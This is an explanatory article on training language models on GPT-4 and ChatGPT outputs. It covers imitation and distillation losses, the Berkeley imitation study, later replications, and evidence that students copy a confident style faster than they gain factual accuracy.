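# Language models trained on GPT-4's outputs: what happens to confident style and to factual accuracy

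## How one language model is trained on another's outputs

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It writes by picking one continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers usually train language models on text that people wrote. Since 2022, many have also trained them on text that another model wrote, largely because a strong model's answers cost much less than a human writer's. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or its output probabilities.

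A student model soon writes like its teacher, in fluent, orderly and confident prose, but its answers may not become as reliable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained students on ChatGPT's answers and found that they picked up its style without its factual accuracy. The early experiments used several OpenAI models as teachers, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a result with one teacher may not hold for another.

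### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Software splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters.

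Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, produces a base model. The developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages, along with code, books and academic papers. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Modern models process trillions of tokens over hundreds of days. Barolo stresses that this text limits what a model can later reproduce.

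A base model continues text, so it doesn't always answer a question it is given. It may well write more questions instead, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested the original GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 119 kinds of task. The model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop where an answer should end.

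Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a set of prompts, each with a target answer, that is much smaller than the model's original training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Human labellers wrote the target answers, and a later stage added training on human rankings of the model's outputs. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size.

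Fine-tuning a student takes much less computation than pretraining its base model. Most early students started from LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta. A table in *Vicuna* (2023), a chatbot announcement by the university research group LMSYS, lists about one trillion tokens of pretraining text for LLaMA and 82,000 GPU-hours for the 7B version (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 7B model in three hours on eight processors, which is 24 GPU-hours, or less than a three-thousandth of the pretraining total.

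### Imitation, step by step

An imitation model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned only on text generated by a closed model. Companies sell access to closed models through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. Customers cannot see the training data or the parameters, and usually cannot see the probability the model assigned to each token. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) used about the simplest version of this method in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, where they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on GPT-4's answers.

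The first step is to choose a set of prompts. "Instruction Tuning with GPT-4" used 52,000 instructions from the earlier Alpaca project, but a developer can also write prompts by hand, have a model generate them, or collect conversations that users have posted online. The choice matters because the student model is trained to imitate the teacher model only on what the prompts cover.

Next they sent each prompt to GPT-4 once and kept the answer, which was limited to 512 tokens. Under their settings, GPT-4 drew each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a second request could have returned a different answer.

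Many projects filter the answers before training. Wang and colleagues, for instance, removed duplicates and answers that only repeated the input. Their rules did not test whether an answer was correct, and checking tens of thousands of answers by hand would cancel out much of the savings that make the method attractive.

Then comes the training itself. The student receives a prompt and computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The training procedure looks up the token that the teacher actually wrote and shifts the student's parameters to make that token more probable. The student then receives the prompt plus the teacher's first token and predicts the second, and so on to the end of the answer. (In practice the hardware handles all these positions at once.)

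### The imitation loss

The quantity that training tries to reduce is the loss. For imitation it is the average negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log q_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\; y_{i,<t}\right)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, the only thing that changes during training.
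- $N$ is the number of prompt–answer pairs, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt.
- $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer to that prompt, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything in the answer before it.
- $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th answer in tokens, and $M$ is the total length of all the answers.
- $q_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token at that point, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

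If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. The prompt's tokens add nothing, because the student has to learn to answer prompts, not write them. This formula averages over tokens. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, averages over answers instead, but this changes the result only by a constant factor.

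The training loss has no term for factual accuracy. If GPT-4 wrote a wrong date, the loss falls as the student model gives that date more probability, just as it would for a correct one.

Chen and colleagues point to two other weaknesses. The student is trained only on good answers, so it gets no signal about the mistakes it tends to make. It also always continues the teacher's text in training but has to continue its own in use, so an early mistake can make the rest of its answer worse.

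### What the text leaves out

Suppose a user asks the teacher model for the capital of Tanzania. For the token that names the city, the teacher gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.90, "Dar es Salaam" 0.08, and everything else a combined 0.02. (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity.) The output will most likely contain "Dodoma" without showing that the teacher gave "Dar es Salaam" a probability of 0.08.

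A developer with access to the probabilities can train on all of them. The loss at one position is then

$$-\sum_{k\in V} p\left(k\mid x,\; y_{<t}\right)\,\log q_\theta\left(k\mid x,\; y_{<t}\right)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $p$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student with enough capacity would end up at 0.90 and 0.08 as well, and would pick up the teacher's doubt along with its answer. If $p$ puts everything on one token, the sum shrinks to the negative log-probability of that token, which is the imitation loss again. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out both versions for machine translation and treated the text-only one as ordinary training on a new dataset that the teacher happens to have written. Other names for the pair are soft and hard distillation,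 or white-box and black-box.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave distillation its name, explains why the small probabilities matter. In its example, an image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Such ratios carry information about how the classifier generalises. The researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its general bias against that answer. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the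 large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Text can recover some of this if the developer samples many answers to the same prompt, an option Kim and Rush mention. If the developer asked the teacher the Tanzania question a thousand times, "Dar es Salaam" would appear in about eighty answers. The GPT-4 data has one answer per prompt, so the student is trained on only one sample.

Training on text alone can still work. In the same translation experiments, a student trained on the teacher's translations did better from English to German than one trained on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and about as well from Thai to English. The English–German training set had four million sentences, all for translation, the only task on which the student was tested. An imitation model usually has tens of thousands of examples, spread across everything a user might ask.

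*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose their probabilities, so developers often have to train on the text those models generate.

### Style, factual accuracy and calibration

Suppose a model answers the Tanzania question with "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. It took over from Dar es Salaam in 1974 and is now the country's largest city." Suppose it also assigns 95% confidence to each of these three claims.

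An answer's style is its length, layout, word choice and tone. This answer would score well on style because it is short, direct and easy to read. It also has an authoritative tone, which presents claims as settled, without hedges or admissions of ignorance.

Factual accuracy is the share of claims that are true. Here it is two out of three, because Dar es Salaam is still the largest city. The third claim is a hallucination, a false or unsupported claim stated as fact.

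Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$$

for every level of confidence $c$, so that 95 in every 100 claims made at 95% turn out true. The invented answer has 95% confidence and 67% accuracy, which looks overconfident, although three claims are far too few to establish that and a real test would pool hundreds.

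Accuracy, calibration and style can change independently. If the answer had ended "and may now be the country's largest city, though I am not sure", with the model's confidence in that claim lowered to 30%, it would have been better calibrated but no more accurate, and some readers would have liked its style less. The model could also have abstained by leaving out the claim and writing that it did not know which city was largest. Tone does not always match confidence, since a model can write a flat assertion when its probabilities are widely spread.

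### The first imitation models

*Self-Instruct*, from December 2022, used GPT-3 as both teacher and student. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 example tasks, showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, and had it invent more and then answer them. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its wording differed enough from all the others. The pool grew to about 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning on this material raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Yet when one author checked 200 of the examples, only 58% had a correct and acceptable output. Since GPT-3 was its own teacher, the gain cannot have come from a teacher that knew more. GPT-3 seems to have mostly learned what a response to an instruction looks like.

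In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short answers of text-davinci-003. They also reported that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

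Vicuna came out later that month. LMSYS made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats, so it didn't need to query ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 served only as the judge model, rating answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, which led to the well-known claim that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because LLaMA 13B without fine-tuning scored 74% of Vicuna's total when GPT-4 compared those two.

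In April 2023, Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on GPT-4's answers to the instructions used to train Alpaca. Alpaca is the same base model trained on a weaker model's answers, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of a better teacher. Crowd workers compared the two models' responses to 252 instructions and judged the GPT-4-trained model more helpful, by 54% of the votes to 20%, but not more honest. On honesty, a tie was the most common verdict, and Alpaca received slightly more of the remaining votes. The honesty criterion covered both true information and the expression of uncertainty, so these votes can't be used to separate accuracy from calibration, and a tie may mean only that a rater saw no difference.

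Training on model outputs remains common in 2026. Chen and colleagues call fine-tuning on the teacher model's text the de facto standard when a developer can reach the teacher only through an API. Techzine reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude so that it could train on Claude's outputs.

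## The Berkeley experiment on ChatGPT imitators

By the spring of 2023, Alpaca, Vicuna and similar imitation models had persuaded many people in the technology industry that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones. In April, seven researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released their own imitation model, Koala, a chatbot trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. In May the same seven, joined by Charlie Snell, published a paper arguing against this kind of imitation (Gudibande et al., 2023). They trained a series of models on ChatGPT's outputs, had people rate them, and then tested the models' factual knowledge.

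### The students and their training data

The researchers fine-tuned three base models: the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see how more of the teacher's writing would affect the models.

The researchers trained most of the student models on a collection called ShareGPT-Mix. About 50,000 of its conversations came from ShareGPT, after the researchers had removed duplicates and non-English chats from about 90,000. Another 27,000 answers came from a public set of questions with ChatGPT's replies, and 10,000 came from ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers. The requests were varied, and few had similar wording. In a small sample that the researchers sorted by hand, about a third asked for a piece of writing and only about a sixth asked a general question.

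For comparison, the researchers also built a small, narrow dataset around Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, such as who sang a song or when a film came out. They collected 6,000 new question-answer pairs by taking ten from the benchmark, showing ChatGPT five at a time and asking for similar but distinct pairs with answers of a few words. They call training on such data "local imitation", because it copies ChatGPT on one task, and training on datasets like ShareGPT-Mix "broad imitation".

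### What the raters preferred

The human raters were 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared two unlabelled answers to each prompt, one from ChatGPT and one from a student, and chose the better answer or called them equal. Each of the 255 prompts received three ratings, and the majority decided. The researchers left out prompts about code because they did not think crowd workers could check the answers reliably.

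Raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it isn't the share of answers they preferred. It is still high for a 13B model, and Gudibande and colleagues say the quality surprised them at first. GPT-4, judging answers to the same prompts, favoured ChatGPT somewhat more often than the crowd workers did. Otherwise the two sets of ratings followed the same pattern, staying roughly flat as the amount of training text grew but rising with the size of the base model.

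### Accuracy on factual questions

The test on Natural Questions gave a very different result. Each model received three examples and an instruction to answer in one or two words. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Training data (teacher: ChatGPT) | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| ShareGPT-Mix (broad) | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs (targeted) | 22% | 27% |

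ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation therefore widened the gap between both models and ChatGPT. Afterward, the 13B model answered fewer questions correctly than the 7B model had before any imitation.

The targeted pairs came from the same teacher and raised accuracy in both student models. They closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, but only 5 of the 14 points for the 7B model. Gudibande and colleagues write that local imitation "quickly approaches" ChatGPT's accuracy, which is fair for the 13B model but somewhat overstates the 7B model's improvement.

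It is less clear what the targeted students learned. The researchers modelled their 6,000 pairs on the benchmark, and one of the ten seed questions appears as an example in the test prompt. But a set that small can't contain many of the facts needed for the test. Much of the gain probably came from practice at retrieving names and dates that the base model already held, though the experiment doesn't separate this from learning new facts.

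In the first version of the study, the researchers also tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Broad imitation didn't improve scores on either, and training on more of ChatGPT's text didn't help.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and fine-tuning. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and they think it unreasonable to expect a student model to make up the difference by fine-tuning on at least a thousand times less text than it saw in pretraining. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has. They also warn, partly crediting OpenAI's John Schulman, that training on a better-informed teacher model's answers may teach a student to guess.

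### How closely the style matched

To measure style, the researchers compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also gave ChatGPT each prompt a second time. Two answers from the same model differ somewhat by chance, so their similarity gives a rough upper limit on how closely any imitator could match ChatGPT.

| Compared with ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA, no imitation | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
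|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The imitators' authoritative tone reached its maximum within the first 20 million tokens of training data. Their use of lists took longer to develop but nearly matched ChatGPT's at 150 million tokens. Their word choice never fully matched ChatGPT's, which is unsurprising because answers that make different claims must use some different words.

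### The actor-critic answer

The paper prints one pair of answers in full, to a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both methods train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE lets the program act for a while, adds up the rewards, and makes the actions it took more or less probable according to the total. Luck strongly affects these totals, so the learning is noisy. An actor-critic method also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. The method then adjusts the program's behaviour (the "actor") according to whether the result was better or worse than the critic's estimate, which removes much of the noise.

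ChatGPT's answer gives roughly this account in an introductory paragraph, a numbered list of three changes and a closing summary. The researchers mark it as mostly correct.

The student's answer has the same layout and correctly begins with the point that actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE by combining an actor with a critic. The actor is the policy, the rule by which the program picks its actions. The four bullet points that follow are all wrong.

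- The first contrasts the single critic of actor-critic methods with REINFORCE's separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic.
- The second makes the same contrast for actors, but REINFORCE has one policy that covers all actions.
- The third credits actor-critic methods with learning "the policy and actor simultaneously". These are two names for one thing, as the answer's own first sentence has just indicated.
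- The fourth claims that actor-critic methods use an "optimistic" estimate of future reward, where REINFORCE relies on the critic's. Optimism is not part of the method, and again REINFORCE has no critic to rely on.

Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, though its opening sentence is at least partly accurate. A reader who didn't know the subject would see no sign of a problem in the wording. The researchers chose this example themselves, so it can't show how common such answers are. They argue that confident wording deceives crowd workers who lack expertise or time, which would explain how a student model could keep its high ratings as its accuracy fell.

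### Refusals and better base models

Imitation did transfer one useful behaviour, a tendency to produce less toxic text. The researchers gave the models RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. The more ChatGPT text a model had trained on, the less toxic its output became. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to decline questionable requests, as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do. They conclude that imitation works well for a developer who already has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying for human-written training answers.

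The researchers also found that a larger base model helped much more than additional training text. Ratings from people and from GPT-4 rose with size, as did benchmark scores. The comparison covers only three sizes, and the smallest model, GPT-2, is four years older than LLaMA and comes from a different developer, so the trend mixes size with other differences in pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.

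### What changed in the conference version

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published the study at the ICLR conference in 2024 under a slightly different title, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They left the Natural Questions results unchanged but softened their conclusion. In the 2023 abstract, they had concluded that "model imitation is a false promise". In the new one, they acknowledge that imitation can be useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but argue that it falls short in other ways. They also dropped the claim that an "unwieldy" amount of imitation data could close the gap.

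The new version adds GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, on which broad imitation again brought no improvement. It also adds a second targeted task, summarisation. The researchers had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages from an online collection, trained student models on the summaries, and tested them on news articles. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

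| Training data (teacher: ChatGPT) | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| ShareGPT-Mix (broad) | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT's summaries (targeted) | 29.2 | 33.6 |

ChatGPT scored 39.9. These scores seem to conflict with a sentence the authors kept from the first version, which says that broad imitation didn't improve results on any benchmark they measured. Here it helped both students, and for the 7B model it did nearly as well as the targeted data. Summarisation may be different because the article supplies the facts, so the student doesn't have to recall them. Word-overlap scores also rise when the output is written like a summary, whether or not it is accurate.

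### Reasons for caution

Gudibande and colleagues name three things that could change their conclusions. ChatGPT's secret training data may have included some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap between it and the students. The students learned only by supervised training on finished answers, although a developer could also use the teacher to rank or criticise a student's own attempts. The researchers also gathered their data in simple ways, and a more selective choice of prompts might have taught the students more.

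The researchers raise a fourth problem in their results section, and it probably matters most for the Natural Questions figures. Training on ShareGPT-Mix makes a model write conversational answers, but the benchmark's answers are one or two words long and only an exact match counts. A correct answer inside a longer sentence gets no credit. The researchers believe this mismatch caused the drops in score, and they leave open whether mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data would prevent them. If they are right, the fall from 20% to 15% doesn't show that the 13B model lost a quarter of its knowledge, though the model gained nothing the test could detect.

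The age and size of the models limit how far the results apply today, though the paper does not list this among its limitations. The largest student had 13 billion parameters, and the teacher was the ChatGPT of early 2023.

### GPT-4 as the teacher

The Berkeley group used GPT-4 only as a judge. The closest test of training on GPT-4's outputs came a month later. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on twelve instruction datasets and ran the same tests on every model. Two of the datasets are the Alpaca data, with answers from text-davinci-003, and the version by Peng and colleagues, with GPT-4's answers to the same instructions. A third is a copy of ShareGPT. The table gives the results for LLaMA 13B.

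| Test | Base model | Answers from text-davinci-003 | Answers from GPT-4 | ShareGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 judging | – | 21.9% | 63.1% | 70.5% |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| MMLU, five examples | 46.4 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| TyDiQA, closed-book | 11.5 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 26.2 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
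| Grade-school maths, with written reasoning | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 27.0 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 34.1 |

Replacing text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 as the teacher almost tripled the student's win rate. Some of that increase is due to length, since GPT-4's answers were on average two and a half times as long and judge models tend to score longer answers higher. The change of teacher raised the student's MMLU score by less than two points, and by only 0.2 when the prompt included examples.

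Even a gain on MMLU may not mean that the teacher passed on any facts. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced these base models, reports that brief instruction training raised the 65B version's score from 63.4 to 68.9. Wang and colleagues got their best MMLU result from a single dataset with Flan V2, a collection of existing language exercises with human-written instructions. The model trained on it scored 50.6 without examples. Students of either kind probably learned mostly how to handle the questions.

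Of these tests, closed-book TyDiQA is the most similar to Natural Questions. Its questions are in eleven languages, and the model gets no passage containing the answer. Every GPT-taught student in the table scored below the base model, and GPT-4's student had the lowest score of all twelve datasets. These scores are weaker evidence for a stronger form of the Berkeley result than they seem, because GPT-4's student fell just as sharply, from 43.2 to 23.5, when the prompt did include a passage with the answer. Missing facts can't explain that second drop. Wang and colleagues suspect that students forgot some of their other languages during training on mostly English data, and the scoring also penalises long answers.

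The best evidence for the stronger teacher comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Two trained classifiers marked 69.0% of the GPT-4 student's answers as truthful, against 39.9% for the student of text-davinci-003. The share of informative answers fell from 99.9% to 87.5%, so part of the improvement came from evasive answers. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative still rose by 17 points, which evasion can't explain. A student of GPT-4 evidently can learn to avoid popular falsehoods, which is a real gain in accuracy, though narrower than recalling more facts. The Berkeley study had no test of this kind.

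GPT-4's refusals also transferred to the students. On ToxiGen, which tries to draw out hateful text about particular groups, the 13B student produced toxic output 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that their students had overfitted and were refusing anything even moderately toxic, rather than assessing each request as GPT-4 would.

### Where later results agree and disagree

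Replying directly to the Berkeley paper, Wang and colleagues agree that existing datasets don't bring student models close to strong closed models. But based on the differences between datasets, they think imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

The ShareGPT column above seems to support them, since it shows gains on several tests where the Berkeley group found none, but much of the disagreement disappears under the Berkeley group's test conditions. The group gave five examples with each MMLU question and allowed one attempt at each programming problem. Under those conditions, the model Wang and colleagues trained on ShareGPT gained 1.3 points on MMLU and nothing on HumanEval. The maths results are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues' model improved from 14.5% to 27.0% on a sample of 200 problems, while the Berkeley models did not improve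 on the same benchmark. The two groups cleaned ShareGPT differently, and one trained for two passes over the data while the other trained for one, but neither paper establishes whether these differences explain the gap.

Later work on factual recall mostly supports the Berkeley group. Larger models also lost accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B on ShareGPT, its closed-book TyDiQA score fell from 18.1 to 9.8. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared several base models with their instruction-trained versions, including LLaMA with Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. With examples in the prompt, the trained versions did worse on every measure. Without examples, the base models wrote long answers and lost points under exact matching, but they scored higher on a measure that only checks whether the text contains the right answer.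 Wordiness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the decline the Berkeley group saw.

Accuracy can also decline when a model is fine-tuned on answers written by people. *FLAME* (2024) reports that after such fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B's score on a measure of factual precision in biographies fell from 53.1 to 44.7, and its answers tended to get longer. The Berkeley experiment had no models trained on human-written answers, so it couldn't have separated the effect of imitating ChatGPT from the effect of this kind of fine-tuning in general.

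The claim about base models has also held up, and the evidence for it is now cleaner than what the Berkeley group had. Wang and colleagues trained four base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-generated data. Models pretrained on more text scored higher on MMLU: 32.6 for OPT (180 billion tokens), 34.8 for Pythia (300 billion), 44.8 for LLaMA (one trillion) and 49.2 for Llama-2 (two trillion).

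In the prompts they wrote themselves, the Berkeley researchers asked ChatGPT for short answers and summaries, not explanations. In June 2023, Microsoft researchers tried explanations, training Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on answers they had asked GPT-4 to write out step by step.

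## Why style is learned faster than facts

The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT after 20 million tokens, but no amount of that text improved their recall of facts. The same answers contained both the tone and the facts, and the imitation loss weights every token equally. Much of the difference probably arises because the tone repeats across answers more often than any one fact does.

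### Counting the repetitions

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer collects 50,000 answers from a teacher model, each 300 tokens long, or 15 million tokens in all. In 40,000 of the answers, the teacher uses a numbered list and closes with a summary that begins "Overall". Each answer also contains three facts, such as names, dates and quantities, of five tokens each, or 15 tokens in total. The whole dataset therefore contains 150,000 facts, each of which appears once.

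Training works through the answers in batches and adjusts the student's parameters after each batch. With 100 answers to a batch, one pass over the data takes 500 adjustments. About 80 answers in every batch end with "Overall", so practically all 500 adjustments make that ending more probable. A given fact appears in only one batch, alongside 299 other facts.

The adjustments for style also reinforce each other. Each example changes the parameters slightly, and that change can be pictured as an arrow. The arrows for 40,000 closing summaries point in much the same direction, so their sum is nearly 40,000 times as long as one arrow. If the arrows for 40,000 different facts point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 200 times as long as one arrow (the square root of 40,000), and hardly any of that change helps the model learn a particular fact. The difference is smaller in real data,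 because a teacher model mentions famous facts in many answers and learning one fact can help with a related one.

The size of each push depends on what the student still has to learn. Let $z$ be the raw score that the student gives the teacher's token, and $q$ the probability that results from it. Raising $z$ reduces the loss at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial\,(-\log q)}{\partial z}=1-q$$

The training push towards a token is one minus the probability the student model already gives it, so it is 0.99 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.05 at 0.95. Once the student reliably writes "Overall", more summaries containing the word barely change the model, which fits the early levelling-off of tone in the Berkeley student models. A rare fact still gets a large push, but only once per pass through the training data.

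### Tones and news events

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) compared how well the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, learned style and facts. They converted 1,500 chatbot exchanges into ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and fine-tuned a separate model on 500 to 700 exchanges in each tone. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched 96.3% of their answers to the right tone. They also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its pretraining data ended. The model then correctly answered 11% of questions about the articles.

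A tone amounts to an estimated 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. Picking the right name from a thousand candidates takes about 10 bits. At that rate, the 150,000 facts in the invented dataset would come to 1.5 million bits if they were unrelated.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because training went through the Wikipedia articles 40 times. The model practiced predicting the articles but was tested on questions. In nearly 4,000 fine-tuning runs, Zhao and colleagues found that question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, and that numbers were harder to retain than categories. They found no significant difference between information about a real-world entity and information about the persona the model was supposed to adopt. They conclude that facts are not inherently harder to fine-tune than style. The counting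 argument can still hold, because a typical imitation dataset contains far more facts than styles and repeats each fact far less.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A student model also learns style quickly because its base model was already trained on text in that style. The web has many numbered lists, how-to guides and polite replies to strangers, so fine-tuning only has to make one familiar way of writing the default.

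In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a base model to act as an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

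The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without using a teacher model. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts widely but kept the style of the answers consistent.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer it to a 65B version of Alpaca, which had trained on 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003. In a separate test with LLaMA 7B, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of training examples up to sixteenfold, and ChatGPT's ratings of the answers did not improve. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies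 in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

These are all judgements of quality, and the researchers did not measure factual accuracy separately. That matters because LIMA can get facts wrong. In an essay about the Apollo 11 landing, printed in the paper, it credits Neil Armstrong with the first step on the Moon and a few lines later has Buzz Aldrin step out before him. The researchers also found that as training continued, LIMA got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, while ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers more highly. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a thousand examples can produce an assistant's manner, but only indirect evidence about where its knowledge came from.

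### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model one token at a time.

1. The fine-tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
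3. The researchers look up where the base model ranked the token that the fine-tuned model chose. They call the position "unshifted" if the rank is first, "marginal" if it is second or third, and "shifted" if it is lower.

The researchers ran this comparison on 1,000 questions with Llama-2 7B and its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human preferences. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining positions, nearly 8%, count as shifted, which is slightly above the 5% to 7% range the researchers give for the three pairs of models they tested. Another of those pairs was Llama-2 and Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

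The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", along with the vocabulary of refusals and safety warnings. In one example the answer was "Chihuahua", and the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were all unshifted. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could give the answer itself. The differences also shrank as an answer went on.

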